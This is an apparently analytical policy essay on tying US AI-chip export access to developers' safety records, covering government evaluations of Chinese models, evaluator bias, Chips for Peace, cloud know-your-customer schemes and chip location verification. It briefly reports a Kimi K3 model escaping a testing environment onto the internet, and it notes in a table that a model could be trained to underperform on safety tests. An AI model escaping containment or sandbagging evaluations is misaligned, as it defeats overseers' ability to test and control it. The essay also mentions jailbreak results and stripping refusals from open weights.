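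Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has the same weakness. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint report by Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI, the model's safeguards did not stop it from building exploits or attacking networks. It completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network with no defenders in one of ten attempts. The leading American models got much further on average, but the testers had switched off the outer safeguards that those models have in public use.

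These results show a gap in safeguards between the best American models and the Chinese ones, and a large difference between Chinese developers. CAISI used different tests for DeepSeek and Zhipu, so their numbers are not directly comparable, but one model answered nearly every malicious request under a jailbreak while the other refused most of them.

For its safeguard tests, CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights and ran the model on its own servers, but it tested the American models with the extra filters that their developers add to the public versions. This is the right comparison for judging what an attacker can get hold of, because an attacker can also download GLM-5.2 and strip out its refusals. It is unfair to Zhipu as a measure of how carefully the company runs its own service.

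### How officials used the results

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the DeepSeek tests as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said they showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI had tested one Chinese developer, so its results don't support a conclusion about foreign AI in general. The developer with the lowest score on the institute's index is French.

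In November 2026 a report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China cited a government finding that Zhipu's model was the most cyber-capable open-weight model yet released. The committees wanted to keep Chinese models out of federal systems and sensitive infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. The administration was considering a milder step. Officials had discussed making American companies publicly disclose their use of Chinese models, which would discourage the practice without new restrictions that might anger Beijing, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

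These measures all concern who may use Chinese models. BIS has not made chip licences depend on CAISI's results, although the two agencies answer to the same Secretary.

### The evaluators' own interests

CAISI is not a neutral evaluator. The U.S. Department of Commerce tasked it with representing American interests abroad and helping to "ensure US dominance of international AI standards", and President Trump's AI Action Plan directed it to publish evaluations of Chinese models.

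Politics has also affected what CAISI publishes. It tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of the model's release, but the results stayed inside the Commerce Department for months, according to a former State Department official in Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026). The official is not neutral, since he wants Washington to "degrade China's AI developers". In June 2026 officials told CAISI to stop issuing public reports (Gizmodo, *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*). Senator Ted Budd, citing the risks of Chinese models, wrote to ask them to reverse the decision (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 appeared in July.

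The agency has also had trouble keeping a director. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to Lutnick that the government had removed the AI researcher Collin Burns four days after he took over, which many people attributed to hostility towards his former employer, Anthropic. By November CAISI had a new name and no permanent head, it had stopped publishing again, and its staff were reporting informally to the White House, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

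CAISI has published cost comparisons that favor both American and Chinese models. In 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than comparable American ones, but in spring 2026 it found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper on five of seven benchmarks (CAISI, 2026). It chose those benchmarks before seeing the results, though some are private, so outsiders cannot repeat them. Its choice of models is a bigger problem than its arithmetic. The American models it named as comparisons came from OpenAI and Anthropic, the two highest scorers on the institute's index, so its reports don't show how an xAI model compares with GLM-5.2. The British institute, by contrast, had published only on American systems until 2026, as Just Security points out.

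Evaluators in China have the opposite interest to CAISI, but the two sets of findings agree to a surprising extent. Concordia AI's first monitoring report, for the third quarter of 2025, applied one set of tests to models from 15 developers around the world. According to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, only Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT families consistently scored above 80 for the strength of their safeguards. Concordia AI is based in Beijing and had little reason to favour two American companies, so this is probably the best evidence that they lead. It is also evidence against a purely national explanation, since Google's models, like the Chinese ones, did not consistently score above 80. On a separate test of honesty, only four models scored above 80 and 30 per cent scored below 50.

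CAICT, a Chinese state think tank, rated 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu in July 2025. It put one in its safest category, three at low risk and nine at medium risk, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. The other two were presumably worse. CAICT reports most of its results without naming the model, so customers cannot use them to choose a careful developer. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a state-affiliated think tank found most coding models lacked sufficient safeguards against cyber misuse. CAISI found much the same weakness in GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.

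### Whether a careful developer could still be made to serve its army

Defenders of the chip rules can accept all these scores and still argue that the scores don't measure their main concern, the Chinese government's control over developers. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner wrote that the developers of models used by American companies increasingly "answer to Beijing". Under China's intelligence law, even a developer that tests its models thoroughly may have to hand them to the armed forces.

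Good test results do not seem to be enough reason to give Zhipu chips. Even if Zhipu matched Anthropic's score next year, the Chinese government could still order it to remove the safeguards for official use, and a model that follows instructions reliably would, if anything, be more useful to an army. The index cannot settle whether Zhipu would be safe to supply, because it does not try to measure how far a company could resist its government, and the institute says it has too little public information to judge how well companies protect their weights.

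The US government may also try to compel AI developers, as Hegseth did when he threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic. Anthropic could refuse publicly and sue, which a Chinese company could hardly do. The index's experts treat military use as a possible harm whichever army is involved, and they criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements". The US government, by contrast, objects more to the Chinese military's involvement than to compulsion.

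The argument also covers only the dangers that come from the Chinese state. In September and October 2026 an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks, reportedly with a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. Nobody had to compel DeepSeek, because anyone could download the model. In August, according to Khanna, Kimi K3 got out of a testing environment and onto the open internet. The risk in cases like these depends on how a developer tests its models and whether it publishes the weights, and a safety record describes both.

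The fear that Beijing could coerce Chinese developers also gives Washington no reason to ignore the safety records of American and allied developers. That fear can justify denying chips to Zhipu, but it cannot explain why xAI gets chips on the same terms as Google. In September 2026 Trump asked the leading American companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, and his administration has not said how it will check whether they comply.

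## Proposals to tie access to conduct or safety

In 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who then ran the start-up Inflection, suggested that the United States restrict its best chips to buyers who accept minimum AI standards. No government appears to have done this. Researchers have since worked out related schemes in more detail, and Congress is close to passing a law on a narrower idea, checking where exported chips end up. Some schemes would base access on a state's conduct, some on a developer's, and some only on who has the chips.

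### Chips for Peace

*Chips for Peace*, by O'Keefe (2024), a legal researcher who used to work at OpenAI, proposes an agreement among states. Members would regulate their own leading developers against catastrophic risks, share the benefits of AI with poorer members, and keep advanced chips and large-scale cloud computing from countries that stay outside. The threat of losing chips would hold the agreement together.

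Members would negotiate safety standards through a central organisation and write them into national law. The organisation's experts would carry out inspections, and member states would also review one another. The more powerful members would use their intelligence services and diplomacy to find and correct lapses. A state that persistently fell short could be expelled, and would then lose access to advanced chips and models.

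Every company in Vietnam needs a licence to buy H100s because of the country group Vietnam is in. Under O'Keefe's plan the Vietnamese government could change that, but it would have to require developers to test powerful models for dangerous abilities, monitor who uses the most computing power in its data centres, and admit inspectors. A Vietnamese company could lobby for these measures but could not adopt them on its own. A careful developer would get nothing from the plan if its country refused to join, while a careless developer in a member state would keep its chips for as long as the regulator there tolerated its conduct.

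O'Keefe's plan would base access on a government's conduct instead of its country's alliances. This is an improvement for governments but does less for developers. The plan would also bind the US government. The voluntary safety pact that Trump asked American companies to follow would not meet the plan's first commitment.

O'Keefe acknowledges that a state might join, collect chips and model weights, and then leave with them. Of the benefits he lists, computing capacity that stays in a member's data centre seems the safest, because the provider can switch it off. He also leaves open whether to admit China. By his account, the United States and its allies contribute more than 90 per cent of the value of the chip supply chain, but if China builds its own supply chain, the plan would be much weaker without China.

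In *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), Chatham House doubts that the leverage from export controls will last, because developers are getting more from weaker chips and the grey market is growing faster than the agencies that police it. Losing that leverage would weaken any scheme that offers chips as a reward. For now the reward still seems to have some value, since Chinese companies were hurrying to secure computing capacity abroad in November 2026.

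No government has taken up the plan. Pax Silica, the closest thing to a chip club that the United States has founded, aims to secure supplies.

### The nuclear precedent

O'Keefe took his title from President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, and much of his plan from the system that followed. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear material. In return, they can seek reactors and fuel for peaceful use. In 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members export most nuclear technology, began to require that a country open all its nuclear material to inspection before receiving supplies.

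The inspections are mostly accounting. A country declares its stocks of nuclear material, and inspectors compare the declaration with measurements, seals and camera records. For highly enriched uranium, they aim to detect within about a month the loss of 25 kilograms of uranium-235, roughly enough for a bomb. Formally, friends of the United States face the same test as other countries.

In September 2008, after heavy American lobbying, the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its 1992 condition, which had shut India out because it never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The suppliers had formed the group in response to India's 1974 test of a nuclear device, which used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

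In return for its exemption from the Nuclear Suppliers Group's rules, India agreed to put 14 of its 22 power reactors under inspection, keep up its moratorium on nuclear tests and tighten its export controls. The other eight reactors and the weapons programme stayed outside inspection. Pakistan, which is also outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, wanted a similar deal and did not get one. Conduct can explain part of the difference, because Pakistan's best-known weapons scientist, A.Q. Khan, had sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. But Washington also wanted India as a partner against China, and the group published no criteria for other countries outside the treaty to earn the same exemption. BIS treated the UAE similarly in 2026, citing some good conduct but mostly the country's friendly relations with the United States.

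The precedent does support O'Keefe on one important point. Suppliers can make access depend on inspections for decades, and governments that distrust the United States will accept them. The system also survived an exemption for India, a favoured partner, but China later sold Pakistan more reactors without the group's approval, which many observers took as a response to the Indian deal.

The nuclear system is a good model for checking a country's security record but a poor one for checking its safety record. IAEA safeguards check whether nuclear material has gone missing, and a country can pass them while running its reactors badly. The agency's safety standards are largely advisory, and the main treaty on reactor safety relies on states reviewing one another.

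Chips are also harder to inspect than uranium, because inspectors can measure enrichment from a sample but cannot tell what an H100 has computed by examining it. O'Keefe accepts that chips have far more harmless uses than bomb-grade uranium, and that nuclear inspections took decades to develop. He says less about the treaty's exemption for the five recognised nuclear powers, including the United States and China, which do not have to accept inspections, although they have opened some civilian sites voluntarily. An AI agreement on the same pattern would exempt the two countries whose developers matter most.

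### Cloud companies as gatekeepers

Other proposals would judge developers individually, through the companies that rent them chips. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, adapt the checks that banks use against money laundering.

One proposed scheme would apply only above a threshold of total computing, initially set near the amount used to train GPT-4. Cloud companies bill by the chip-hour, so they can work out from a customer's bill how many operations it has used. As a customer approached the threshold, the company would collect the names of its directors and owners and an outline of the project, check this information against official registries, and watch for use that didn't match the stated purpose. It would report high-risk customers to the government. If safe-development practices became mandatory, the company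 could also ask for confirmation that the customer was following them before providing the computing power.

The same procedure can therefore enforce a rule about conduct or a rule about nationality. Egan and Heim's list of risk factors mixes the two. It includes an unexplained source of funds and an order far larger than current leading models need, but also owners, senior managers or internet addresses with ties to a "country of concern". Egan and Heim did not want those ties to mean automatic refusal. They opposed a blanket ban on Chinese access to the cloud and proposed cutting off only companies on the Entity List, since a provider can see how much computing power a tenant uses and end its access at any time. BIS took up the customer checks in November 2026, but combined them with the headquarters test and a much lower limit.

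*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes a larger role for cloud companies, which would keep records, protect models from theft, verify what customers report, and refuse computing power to those who break the rules. According to the paper, a provider can probably use billing and basic technical data to tell a large training run from the everyday running of a finished model, and to measure how much computing each used. It cannot tell what data a customer trained on, or whether the customer ran a particular safety test, without looking at private code and data. Heim and colleagues hope that "confidential computing", in which protected hardware can prove what program it ran without revealing the contents, will eventually allow such checks.

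The scheme would need a public body to license developers on safety grounds, and the United States doesn't have one. Until it does, a cloud company could at most check a certificate issued by someone else, much as an airline checks a visa.

American banks largely ignored their duty to report large cash transactions until a $500,000 penalty on the Bank of Boston in 1985. Customers then began to split their deposits to stay under the $10,000 reporting threshold. An AI developer could similarly divide its work between computing providers. Splitting one training run is difficult because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but a developer can easily train a base model with one company, generate practice data with another and refine the model with a third. Providers could catch this by comparing customer lists, though Egan and Heim note that US antitrust law may restrict that.

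A fixed threshold also becomes outdated. DeepSeek's training run for V3 took about 10^25 operations, assuming the chips ran at full speed. GPT-4 probably took about twice that, so V3 would have fallen below the original threshold a year after Egan and Heim wrote. They expected this and wanted regular revisions. Another difficulty is that developers with their own data centres, such as Google and xAI, would be checking themselves. Both papers recommend covering such in-house computing, but neither settles how.

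The customer-identification proposal of January 2024 is the closest the United States has come to adopting such a scheme. The European Union has gone further on safety by regulating models and their developers. Under its AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose systemic risk, and its developer must test it for dangers, wherever the developer is based. The penalties for breaking the Act apply to the developer or its model, and cloud companies do not have to check anything before renting out the chips.

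### Checking where a chip is

Location verification is the proposal closest to becoming law. It is a security measure that checks whether a chip is still where the buyer said it would be.

The most promising method is the delay check that BIS suggested to data-centre owners in the AI Diffusion Rule. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip signs a reply with a secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip in Johor can reply to a server in Singapore within a millisecond or two, while a chip in Shenzhen, some 2,600 kilometres away, needs at least 26 milliseconds for the round trip. A smuggler can delay the reply but cannot make it arrive sooner than the distance allows. The method fails if someone extracts the key and replies from a machine near the server. It also cannot locate a chip that has no connection, though a missing reply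 is a reason to investigate.

Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, interviews one of three researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) who compared ways to track chips. They asked whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and found that only delay checks and physical inspections met all four tests. They then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar than delay checks in any of them. The researchers still see serious limits in delay checks and would use inspections to follow up. Tavenner cites one estimate that more than 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, though the scale of smuggling is uncertain.

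The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's staff reacted in private with "yeah, of course we can do this" but put nothing in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The CAIS Action Fund, an AI safety advocacy group, points to working prototypes on the H100. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Washington think tank IAPS, also concluded that a software-only version was feasible and fairly cheap.

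The technical objection looks weaker still since 30 November, when Nvidia said it would require all neoclouds outside the United States, not only its partners in South-east Asia, to run its Fleet Intelligence tool. More than 100,000 chips already use it, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). American neoclouds are exempt, so a Norwegian operator has to accept monitoring that a Texan operator with a worse record can avoid.

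The US House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) has changed considerably in Congress. As Representative Bill Huizenga introduced it, the bill would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every controlled chip sent abroad. Sellers would have had to report chips that turned up in the wrong place or showed signs of tampering. The department would also have studied ways to verify what a chip was computing, and recommended looser controls on some countries for chips that carried the new mechanisms. A buyer in a disfavoured country might therefore have gained easier access to chips by proving where they were.

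The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a softer version of the Chip Security Act on 26 March 2026 by 42 votes to none. This version did not require companies to install tracking or remote switch-off, accepted some existing security practices as sufficient, and let Commerce waive parts of the law to protect American competitiveness, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, the blogger Rehman (2026) points out that the text allowed a year instead of 180 days, and that "periodic" audits need not be surprise visits. An operator that knew the date of an audit could borrow chips to show the auditors.

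Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that on 3 December Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval leaders needed to attach the bill to the annual defence package. The package had not yet passed, but Congress has passed one every year for half a century. According to Eastland, the bill would require "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism". The CSET researchers judged inventory tools, among other methods, insufficiently secure, so the bill may let companies choose a weak method.

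Even a perfect tracking system would only show where a chip is, not how it is being used. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that a processor in a Singapore server could be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. The bill would not let officials switch off a diverted chip. Foster plans a stricter bill next year that would require an advanced processor to verify a licence before it could run, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista* (2026). That would let officials enforce whatever conditions they chose, including safety conditions, but they could just as easily use it to cut off a country that had displeased the President.

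Location data could make an operator's conduct matter more in decisions about access. Officials distrust a Malaysian operator partly because they cannot tell whether its chips are still in Malaysia. If they could, they would have less reason to rely on its nationality instead. But the sponsors of the Chip Security Act have mostly argued for it as a way to keep chips from China. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, spoke of "winning the AI Arms Race" in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026).

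### A test case in Johor

Suppose a Beijing developer wants to rent 5,000 H100s for ten weeks from a Malaysian operator in Johor, to train a model using 10^25 operations. That is well over the November threshold, so the operator needs a licence, and BIS would review the application case by case. Under existing law, BIS could make the licence conditional on evidence from the developer.

| Evidence | Who checks it | What the developer could fake |
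|---|---|---|
| Owners, directors and funding | The operator, against company registries | A nominee shareholder who hides a state investor |
| Size of the training run | The operator, from chip-hours | A second run hidden among the first |
| Location of the chips | Delay checks and surprise visits | Little, while the chips' keys stay secret |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | A third country's institute, which repeats them in Johor | A model trained to do badly on the tests |
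| Identity of the tested model | The operator, by comparing digital fingerprints of the files | Nothing in Johor, but anything once a copy leaves |
| Customers of the finished model | An outside auditor, from service records | A military user behind a reseller |

Singapore's AI Safety Institute might do the testing, since Washington and Beijing could perhaps both tolerate it.

The chip-hours are only a rough measure of the computation used. Ten weeks on 5,000 chips is 8.4 million chip-hours, enough for about 3 × 10^25 operations at full speed. Real training runs often achieve only about a third of that, so the declared figure of 10^25 is plausible. But a developer with unusually efficient software could fit in a second, undeclared run without changing the bill. The operator could reduce this uncertainty by recording power use and traffic between the chips.

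The main weakness is that the owner can take a copy of the model home. Anyone who holds a model's weights can remove its refusals, so test results then mean little. The licence would have to keep the weights in Johor and let customers use the model only over the network. The weights might still leak. DeepSeek reported that its service produced about 168 billion tokens in one day in February 2025. As plain text that is very roughly 700 gigabytes, about the size of the V3 model, so an operator could not detect a stolen copy from the volume of outgoing data alone.

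A Chinese developer would give up a lot under such a licence. It could not publish its weights, as most of its rivals at home do, and the operator could cut it off at any time. It might accept anyway if it had no other way to get 5,000 good chips. BIS could still refuse, arguing that any work done in Johor frees chips in China for something else, and no evidence about this developer would rebut that argument. But the developer would at least know what to offer. In January 2025 the validated end-user programme gave data-centre owners similar clarity about security requirements, but no programme has ever done so for safety.

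### Measurement, inspectors and politics

Critics of these schemes have good reason to say that nobody can measure safety well enough to allocate chips by it. O'Keefe concedes that the content of the standards is still an open question, and that current methods of controlling models depend on people being able to judge whether the behaviour is good. He proposes testing for specific dangerous abilities instead, and exempting models that lack them from the regime altogether. This helps, but a model may fail to design a pathogen in a test only because the tester was unskilled.

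Another reply is that licensing requires a minimum standard, not a ranking. Nobody can use the July 2026 safety scores to rank Zhipu against Alibaba, but anyone can see whether a company published a safety framework or let outsiders test its model before release. Developers may learn to produce the documents without making their models safer, so for large rentals of computing power, officials should probably give more weight to outside tests than to documents.

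The objection that rivals would never admit inspectors is harder to dismiss. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over possible "backdoor" risks in the H20, and mentioned American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions. American developers would be just as unwilling to show a Chinese inspector their training code. Proponents can answer that the Johor arrangement needs no inspector in either country, and that rivals on worse terms have accepted inspectors before. Under a 1987 missile treaty, Soviet inspectors lived for years outside a missile plant at Magna in Utah, and American inspectors outside one at Votkinsk in Russia. But they were looking for missiles, which are large and hard to hide. O'Keefe hopes that mechanisms built into chips could verify claims about their use without revealing much else, but admits that nobody knows how well these would stand up to a determined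 government.

Officials could also bend a safety test for political ends. Lutnick's use of one Chinese developer's results to warn against foreign AI in general shows how easily this can happen. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets the anti-money-laundering standards that Egan and Heim, like O'Keefe, cite as a model, suspended Russia's membership in February 2023 over the invasion of Ukraine. The suspension was defensible, but it had little to do with how well Russian banks check their customers. Yet over the next two years the task force rejected Ukraine's requests to blacklist Russia, a step that its procedures reserve for countries with seriously deficient controls.

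Proponents could reasonably ask for a published pass mark, the same tests for American developers, and testers from more than one country. Officials could still cheat, but only openly, by giving chips to a developer that had failed or refusing them to one that had passed.
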